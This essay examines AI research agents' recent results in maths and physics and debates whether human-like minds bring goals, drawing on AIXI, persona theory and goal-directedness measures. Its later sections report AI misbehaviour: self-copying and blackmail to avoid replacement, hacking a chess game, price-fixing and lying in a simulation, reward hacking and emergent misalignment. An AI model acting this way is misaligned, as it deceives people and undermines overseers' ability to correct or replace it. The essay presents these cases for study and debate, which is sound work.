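The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model, then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents.

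A mathematician would recognise much of what the agents did. They could read from a stored copy of the internet, run code, discuss ideas and build on partial results. They were more like a research community than a single scientist, though they worked faster than any human community could. They also had little lasting identity. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to it, which can't be done with human researchers.

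The central idea also came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Most people working on the problem used computer simulations to find a promising flow and then proved that it blew up. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needs no computer. He and Córdoba construct an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them in an "infinite cascade" that has a singularity. However, the combined outside force might not be smooth even if the force in every layer was. OpenAI's agents overcame this last obstacle.

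A rival team seems to have done the same on a closely related problem, which led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof that a fluid without friction can blow up under an outside force. Buckmaster called the first machine-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", which suggests that its style, at least, was not very human. The two mathematicians wanted to write it up more elegantly, but word reached OpenAI and they published in a hurry, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

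Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes Buckmaster, who says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all the project's drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It recognises the pair's priority on the problem they solved, and points out that its own Euler result is different because it involves no outside force. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months, a period that includes the pair's breakthrough on August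 15, could not have influenced the model.

The dispute is partly about how much the agents discovered on their own. If the model was trained on the drafts, its proof may rely more on unpublished human work than it appears to. But even by OpenAI's account, the agents started from a strategy that people had developed and published.

### What the results show

A month later, OpenAI published 372 more results on open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. Most of these problems therefore did not need a simulated research community. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another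 27% as solutions of special cases. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro service. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, and OpenAI has withdrawn three others.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. On November 20, Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

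The mix of proofs and counterexamples in AI results looks much like that in human mathematics. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder classed a fifth of AI results as counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, among OpenAI's 372 results. These figures don't support the suspicion that machines succeed by trying endless examples until one refutes a conjecture, but they also don't show how the models found their results. OpenAI released the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372.

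*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports a comparable result in physics. It tested agents on unpublished research calculations, giving them the tools a working physicist would have. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, though a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of the model's answers looked wrong until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

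The test marked only the final answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, also marked the steps, using a detailed scheme for each part of a problem. They gave five models 63 problems that required deriving published results and 43 that required working out what would follow if the theoretical conditions were different. Without tools, the models completely solved between 19% and 74% of the second set. Four of the models did better with tools, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained. The problems and models differ between the two tests, so the gap in scores doesn't prove that Astra's reasoning was faulty, but it does show why we shouldn't judge a system's reasoning by its answers alone.

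### Results without scientific reasoning

DENDRAL, one of the first AI programs to produce a scientific result, was easy to check because its developers, from 1965 onwards, wrote explicit rules for listing the molecules that might explain a set of measurements and eliminating those that didn't fit. Language models have no such rules to inspect. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied what research agents wrote and did over more than 25,000 runs.

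They tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ran with two scaffolds. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and its requests to use tools in a single stream of text, and in the other it used a structured format for the requests. The tasks covered eight areas. Some had a clear procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Planning how to synthesise a molecule was harder, because it involved searching through many possible routes. Three areas required the agent to form hypotheses and test them:

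- identifying a molecule from its spectra;
- working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit;
- finding out which metal ions were in a solution.

In the last of these, the agent could add reagents, heat the sample or perform flame tests in a simulated laboratory. The easiest version had three to five candidate ions and the hardest had fifteen or more, some of which reacted similarly. The sample was limited, so the agent had to choose tests that would distinguish the remaining candidates.

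Agents scored almost perfectly on the guided versions of some procedural tasks. On the hardest versions of the ion and molecule problems, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%. The researchers also tested the models' knowledge and reasoning in each area with separate questions, and used the results to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model explained, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. The study compared two fairly simple scaffolds, so a very different one, such as AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop, might matter more.

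To study the agents' reasoning, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of their records. It marked where an agent stated a hypothesis, gathered evidence, tested a prediction or changed its position, and how these steps were connected.

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Gathers a result and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| States a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
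| Forms a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| Never updates a belief | 71% |
| Revises a belief because evidence refutes it | 26% |
| Uses several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% in the first row is the share of records in which agents left evidence unused, not the share of evidence they ignored. This happened in 82% of records on procedural tasks, where it did less harm, and in 60% on tasks that required hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents reasoned in much the same way whatever the task demanded. The difference suggests that they adapted a little, though 60% is still bad when the whole task is to draw conclusions from evidence. Agents also left hypotheses untested more often on the tasks that required them, in 63% of records.

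The labels are probably reliable as descriptions of the text. On a sample of 25 records, human experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with Claude 95.7% of the time. But an agent might use a result without saying so in writing, or write a justification that didn't affect its choice.

The researchers then tried giving agents a head start by replaying part of an earlier run, including its reasoning and tool use. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve performance. On the harder tasks, agents benefited only when the replay took them almost to the end. The agents were also unreliable. In the molecule and ion problems, their chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time would have about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

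All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Later models have produced the mathematical and physical results described above, and Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. The April study therefore shouldn't be used as evidence that current agents can't do science. The later models' better results could come from better treatment of evidence, but also from greater knowledge and calculating ability, and PHYRD's findings suggest that gaps in reasoning remained in October.

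Reasoning can also be unscientific and still be human-like. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "increase by two" and proposed only sets that fitted it, so they never found out that any increasing numbers would do. Ríos-García and colleagues compared the agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning, which working scientists don't always meet either. They point out that peer review, replication and the fear of losing a reputation help human scientists stay closer to that ideal. An agent that forgets inconvenient evidence may resemble an individual person quite closely, but it lacks the rest of the scientific community to check its work.

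### Too much like the literature?

Bisht and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the April study, argue that current agents are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They exclude mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds. In materials science, calculating a material's stability may take hours and still give only a rough guide, while trying to make the material can take months and the result then needs interpretation. They don't dispute that agents are useful as "co-scientists", with people handling at least one of the main stages.

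Problem selection is one of the stages they think agents can't handle, because AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data and a convenient way to score answers. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63%. Current tests add to the problem by rewarding a single correct prediction instead of a long investigation in which each result changes the next question.

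Bisht and colleagues are also concerned that models learn from scientific papers, which leave out much of what happens in a laboratory, such as which published recipes don't work as written and which ideas several groups have quietly abandoned. In a 2016 study, a program that learned from a laboratory's unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. Bisht and colleagues add that training on the literature makes a model favour the views most scientists already hold, and that further training on people's preferences strengthens this tendency.

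To test whether models think alike, researchers gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 scientific papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. Each model answered ten times for each paper. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For materials science papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between answers from the same model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. For biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Asking ten different models for one hypothesis each, instead of asking one model ten times, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

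The experiment shows that consulting several models adds less variety than one might hope. Ten specialists who had just read the same paper might also suggest similar follow-ups, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better. It also doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of having read the same literature.

Oddly, this criticism makes the models sound both too human and not human enough. They have learned the consensus in published papers but lack the practical experience that makes a good experimenter suspicious of it. Several of the proposed remedies have little to do with imitating people. Bisht and colleagues suggest training agents in scientific simulators and giving them a permanent record of their hypotheses, in which each has a probability that changes with every result. A scientist could keep such a record too, but a computer is much better suited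 to it.

### Human text, different computation

Language models learn from human text, so their reasoning can read like a person's even when the computation behind it works differently. Anthropic's researchers found an example when they traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When they asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, as taught in school.

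Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model match human behaviour much more closely. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, written as text. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how much each choice wins. Centaur reads the instructions and the person's choices so far, then predicts the next one.

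The fine-tuned Llama predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did. It also beat specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, and still did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure. Its improvement over the original shows that ordinary training on human text had not made Llama's predictions as close to human behaviour as they could be.

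Critics doubt that Centaur works like a mind. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would obey, but in some of the tests Centaur kept predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions. It may have relied on patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat an option that has just won, without understanding the task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur make every choice itself instead of predicting a real person's next one, and its behaviour drifted away from the human participants'.

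Centaur is a useful test case because its developers tried to make it human-like and had an enormous amount of data. If even Centaur can predict people well without sharing the limits of human memory, similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mind. The developers of research agents have less reason to preserve those limits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists advantages that machines have over people, including working without fatigue, analysing enormous datasets and tracking probabilities for a huge number of hypotheses.

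### The human record

AlphaFold shows that a system can make important discoveries without human-like reasoning and without training on what people have written about its subject. FunSearch needed a model that could write code, but not one that understood mathematics the way a mathematician does. The agents that prove theorems use methods closer to those of human mathematicians, which they learned from human writing.

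In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended the work in another. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

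Sauer and the model used the same method, which looks like a real similarity in their steps of thought, at least at the level of a written proof. The model went further than a textbook could, by identifying two new places where the method would work. The computation underneath may still differ from a human's, as it does when Claude adds 36 and 59, and using Sauer's trick doesn't require his motives or sense of self. Training on the human record therefore makes the model like a human mind, but only in some ways.

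*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that if AI scientists succeed, they will show that sophisticated scientific reasoning can come from systems that learn mainly from language, without an explicit model of the world. That is possible, but a network can also develop an internal model of its subject without being programmed with one. People wrote the papers these systems learn from after observing the world and experimenting on it, so the systems also benefit indirectly from those observations.

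It is harder to say whether frontier mathematics requires the human record, because all the systems behind the recent results had it. AlphaZero learned chess and Go better without human games, and mathematics, like those games, has clear rules and a reliable way to check results. A program that began with only axioms and a proof checker might eventually find deep theorems by methods no person has used. But it would have no obvious way of identifying which theorems mathematicians care about, and people might have to translate its ideas into familiar concepts before they could use them.

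## Does a human-like mind come with goals of its own?

A model that has picked up a mathematician's techniques from the human record might have picked up the ambitions too. If a human-like mind always came with goals, every human-like research tool would also be an agent. We can test whether the two always occur together by looking for systems with goals but no human-like mind, and systems with something like a human mind but no goals.

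### AIXI, an agent with nothing human about it

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI deals with its environment in turns. On each turn it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. It starts with no idea what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which favours simple theories in the same way as Bengio's prior, and it drops out as soon as it contradicts something AIXI has observed. The weight of a possible future, ξ, is the total for all the programs q that would produce it:

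ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

On turn k, AIXI's action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ

where a stands for an action, o for an observation, r for a reward and m for the last turn. Each Σ adds up everything that might happen next, and each max picks the best action at that point. In words, AIXI works out the expected total reward of every available action, assuming that it will choose equally well on all later turns, and takes the action with the highest total.

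Suppose it is the last turn and only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under the first program, only the left button does anything, and it lights a green lamp. Under the second, only the right button does anything, and it lights a red lamp. If green gives 1 unit of reward and red gives 3, the expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 0.6 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left. If red gives 5, the expected reward for pressing right rises to 1.0, so AIXI presses right.

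Nothing in this procedure imitates human thought. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter notes that even logical deduction is not built in, though AIXI might learn to reason logically if that earned it more reward. He guesses that a robot controlled by AIXI would probably copy itself if copies served its goals, and raises the possibility that it would threaten its teacher to get more reward. We would call this ambition or malice in a person, but AIXI would do it to increase its total reward. No computer can run the full version of AIXI, but a program that approximates it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

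### The predictor inside AIXI

If we take the rewards and the choice of action out of the formula, ξ remains. Dividing the weight of the history plus a possible next observation by the weight of the history alone gives the probability of that observation. A user can get a forecast for any action, computed from the same programs and weights that AIXI uses. In the lamp example, the predictor gives an 80% chance of green for the left button and a 20% chance of red for the right. Raising the value of red from 3 to 5 changes AIXI's choice but not these forecasts.

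Ray Solomonoff developed the predictor in the 1960s, and Hutter later built the agent, AIXI, by adding actions and rewards to it. In an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, AIXI reduces to Solomonoff's predictor. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's method as a universal solution to passive prediction, though one that no computer can carry out.

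A system that only predicts can also have a guaranteed limit on its total error. For a sequence of yes-or-no events, Solomonoff showed that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up, on average, to no more than about 0.35 times the number of bits needed to describe the true process. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 350, plus a constant, however many predictions the system makes. Hutter says no agent that acts can have a similar guarantee. One reason is that a bad action can close off every later opportunity, while a system that only predicts can still learn from a bad forecast.

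A predictor is easy to turn back into an agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It also predicts how the environment will respond, then takes the action with the best predicted result. Its choices appear to approach AIXI's as it learns. So a system that does almost nothing but predict can still be a full agent, if one small step selects among its predictions by reward.

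Unlike any real system, AIXI is also separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that real agents are part of their environments, which may contain other agents like them. AIXI can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI, since it only considers environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar limitation because its forecasts don't affect the sequence it predicts, whereas people read a real program's forecasts and may act on them. AIXI therefore shows that goals can be separated from knowledge of the world in principle, but not how cleanly they separate in a machine with limited computing power and human readers.

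### Language models as simulators

A language model fresh from pretraining comes close to the opposite case. Pretraining doesn't reward it for getting anything done, but it has to keep track of human motives to predict human writing well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Claude that had only been through pretraining. The model was given a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

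Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call a large language model a simulator and the characters it plays simulacra. They think the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, while a character can appear to have all of them. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object has to stick to it, but a chatbot only has to keep its answers consistent. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, it sometimes names a different object that also fits. Similarly, many possible characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

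This makes a pretrained model a good candidate for something that resembles a human mind but lacks agency, at least in terms of motives. The model represents David's ambition without having it, roughly as a novelist can work out a murderer's plan without intending to kill anyone.

A character's goals start to steer real actions when software carries out what the character writes. No money moves when a character in a story says that it has made a transfer, but it does if a scaffold connects the same model to a bank account and treats the character's words as commands. Shanahan and colleagues say that the distinction between playing an agent and being one then begins to look "a little moot". If the scaffold also keeps the same character in the model's input, the character can pursue its goal over many steps.

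Text can also affect the world more slowly. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. Human writing then moves towards the model's predictions, even though no one gave the model the goal of changing anything. Such feedback does occur, but it doesn't show that any model prefers one result to another.

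### Who has the goals after further training?

Research agents usually run on models trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss models without reinforcement learning, and warn that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down in models that have had it. They also cite experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

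Marks and colleagues think the simulator view mostly holds. In their view, further training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what the system does. One piece of evidence is that when someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as "making paperclips". It's hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded this goal, but it is common in stories about dangerous AI. Researchers have also found internal features that are active when a model processes text about people being secretive or sarcastic. Artificially strengthening these features made the Assistant secretive or sarcastic too.

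Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of the system's agency. The model might have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might run the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program, without using it to pursue any aims. Behaviour is often consistent with both possibilities. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Either a model playing a ruthless businessman or a planner with no character would do that.

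*ANIMASK* (2026) tried to separate an assigned character's influence on behavior from the model's own. Six models played characters from 40 books and scripts, taking over partway through each story. At 3,846 decision points, the study compared what the character did with what the same model did without the character description. In about three cases out of four, the model's usual choice was already one that the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. A laboratory that told a model to play a reckless experimenter might therefore get a fairly careful one. This shows that an assigned character doesn't fully determine how the system acts, but it doesn't reveal a hidden goal, since the caution could come from the Assistant's personality.

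### Did intelligence need agency to evolve?

Chai and Railton give a reason to expect mind-likeness and agency to occur together, although the examples so far suggest that one can exist without the other. The earliest organisms had to find food and avoid danger, which required at least a little agency. Whenever an organism acted on an expectation, the result could show that the expectation was wrong. Organisms that learned from their mistakes solved more problems and survived in more places, and some of their descendants developed much more complicated behaviour. Chai and Railton conclude that intelligence could only have emerged if agency evolved along with it. For the same reason, they expect agency to become increasingly central to AI research.

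This is a convincing account of animals, but evolution keeps only what survives and reproduces. Engineers don't have that restriction, because they can supply a computer with electricity whether or not it acts. An animal that understood its surroundings perfectly but did nothing about them would starve, so we would not expect to find pure predictors in nature even if they were possible.

An animal also has to collect most of its own data, whereas experimenters had already collected AlphaFold's. Even people rely heavily on others for this. Chai and Railton say that humans get most of their knowledge, skills and goals through social learning. Their paper also describes smart glasses that guide the wearer through a task and adjust the instructions based on the results. The glasses are not a pure predictor, because they choose what to tell the wearer, but they show that a system can learn from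 a task while someone else does the physical work.

The rest of the argument still matters. If nobody has done the relevant experiment, someone or something has to choose it and carry it out, and a learner that chooses its own tests may learn faster than one that depends on other people's. Something like natural selection may also be at work today. Developers keep the models that do useful things, so agency may spread among AI systems because customers want it, whether or not intelligence requires it.

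### Measuring goal-directedness

These disputes would be easier to settle if we could measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure of how much better the best-fitting goal predicts the system's behaviour than chance does.

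Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The calculation starts by assuming a goal, so that getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. A mouse may pursue this goal with any degree of reliability, which a number called β represents. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to

e^(β × expected value of the action)

If β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it becomes more certain to go for the cheese. This formula gives the most random behaviour possible for each level of success, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal. The researchers then find the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare the result with random guessing between n options:

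score = average ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best β, about 1.1, predicts exactly that percentage. The average logarithm is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.33. For a coin toss it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is about 0.37 nats per decision, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

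| How often the mouse goes for the cheese | Score per decision, in nats | How much better the goal predicts a typical run of ten decisions than a coin toss does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No better |
| 80% | 0.19 | 7 times |
| 90% | 0.37 | 40 times |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1,024 times |

The measure doesn't depend on how human-like a system is, so a mouse, a chess engine and AIXI can all score highly. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so a weather program whose forecasts don't change the weather has no measurable goal of making it sunny. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because both are equally unlikely to be behaving at random.

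MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will score at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, a research agent that could influence a drug's approval only through this week's test results would score at least as highly for getting those results as for getting the approval. We therefore can't tell from the score which of the two was its ultimate goal.

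The result depends heavily on which outcome we choose to measure. If we allow any goal defined on a system's own actions, every predictable system has the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore tell us little. If we leave out the outcome a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, and the researchers tested it only in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. It is not yet a practical way to find out what goals a large research agent has.

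### How hard do language models try?

A system may do badly because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its relevant ability a model applies to a goal that someone has given it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

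Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill should be enough for 18 cm. If it builds one of 17 cm, its score is 2/3, because it added 2 of the 3 cm that its skill should add. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its skill allows.

The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic simulated tasks with three to five blocks. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate a model's ability, they first tested it on the separate parts of each task, such as finding the height of a single block.

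Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on each task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", though it still fell well short of what it could do, and it did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter.

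All eight models learned from human writing and can sound like people, yet they differed consistently in how goal-directed they were. This suggests that human-like language doesn't determine goal-directedness, and that the rest of a model's training makes a difference. The models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies. The study also measured only the pursuit of goals given in the prompt. A model that had learned to keep its answers short might skip measurements for that reason, and its low score would then reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of goals.

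A high score can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good performance is weaker evidence of a system's aims when the system is more capable, because a system with quite different aims may find it useful to perform well. This is a reason to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend their measure by testing whether goals defined on a network's internal activity help to predict what it does.

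## Is a human-like design more dangerous, or less?

Because an AI research tool can have a human-like mind or goals without having both, designers have some choice about how human-like to make it. Researchers disagree about which choice is safer. Some fear a machine with human drives, because people with power have often misused it. Others fear a machine with drives that no person has ever had. They often mean different things by "human-like", which can refer to the steps in a machine's reasoning, its motives or whether it has a lasting self.

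### Human drives from human text

People want to survive, to get their way and sometimes to deceive each other. Bengio and colleagues expect models that learn from human writing to inherit these motives and perhaps amplify them. They doubt that training AI to imitate people is any safer than training it to maximise reward, and they warn against giving "a pseudo-human mind" immense abilities.

In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his non-profit research organisation, Bengio lists three incidents that alarmed him. One model learned that a new version would replace it and secretly copied its own code into the system where the new version was to run. Claude 4 sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Another model, about to lose at chess, hacked the computer to win. Either imitated fear or simple planning could explain the first two incidents, and the chess-playing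 model wasn't protecting itself.

Bengio contrasts an actor, who learns to imitate people, with a psychologist, who learns to explain them and can study a sociopath without behaving like one. He has proposed a training method that he hopes will produce an AI like the psychologist.

A model can also learn decency from human writing. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that when someone behaves kindly in internet text, the kindness is seldom the first step of a betrayal. A model that imitates such people should mostly learn lasting kindness. Developers can also change the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and others in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AI made the assistant behave better, and including more descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026)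 reports Evan Hubinger's warning that the problem may get much worse when models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the pretraining text portrays such systems as far worse in character.

### Motives that no person has

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have the opposite fear. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's summary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour. Those drives may lead to disaster once the system becomes more powerful or faces a situation unlike its training.

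In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on human text doesn't make a language model human-like. They give the example of an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar as an individual. She doesn't need to get drunk to do this, and getting drunk might make her confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, so a process that kept improving her predictions would keep her sober. People sometimes predict anger by becoming a little angry themselves, but that works because they have the same kind of brain as the person they are predicting. A language model starts with nothing in common with anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model's kindness is a performance by something quite unlike a human.

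The actress analogy is a good argument about prediction but a less convincing guide to what a finished AI system will want, because the actress had wants of her own before she went into the bar. A model fresh from pretraining has no goals from an earlier life to return to. If later training gives it goals, that training has to build them from something, and the model can already play people with goals. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different animals instead of starting again each time.

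Carlsmith also argues that natural selection couldn't make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness are before anyone rewards it for them. Carlsmith admits that a system can understand a value without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes the value more likely to shape the system's motives.

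### Does misbehaviour look human?

One of the best-studied kinds of model misbehaviour, emergent misalignment, makes a good deal of sense as human behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. If alien drives already shape how models behave, misbehaving models should do things that make little sense as human behaviour.

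Marks and colleagues explain the effect of training a model on insecure code by asking what sort of person would write it. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant's whole character more malicious. The same code doesn't have this effect if the prompts ask for it to be insecure, because then the character is only following instructions. In another example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

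MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under more realistic conditions, in models that had learned reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the model's association between cheating of this kind and bad behaviour. A system with alien goals would have little reason to care how people judge cheating. After standard safety training, the model behaved well in ordinary chat but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent, as a research tool would.

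Misalignment in AI models is linked to writing about human villains, but the link is not simple. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four openly available models and found that harmful training strengthened internal features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and turning features down almost eliminated misbehavior in the misaligned ones. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Further training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on stories about villains is apparently not enough, and the model may need examples in which an assistant answers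 like a villain.

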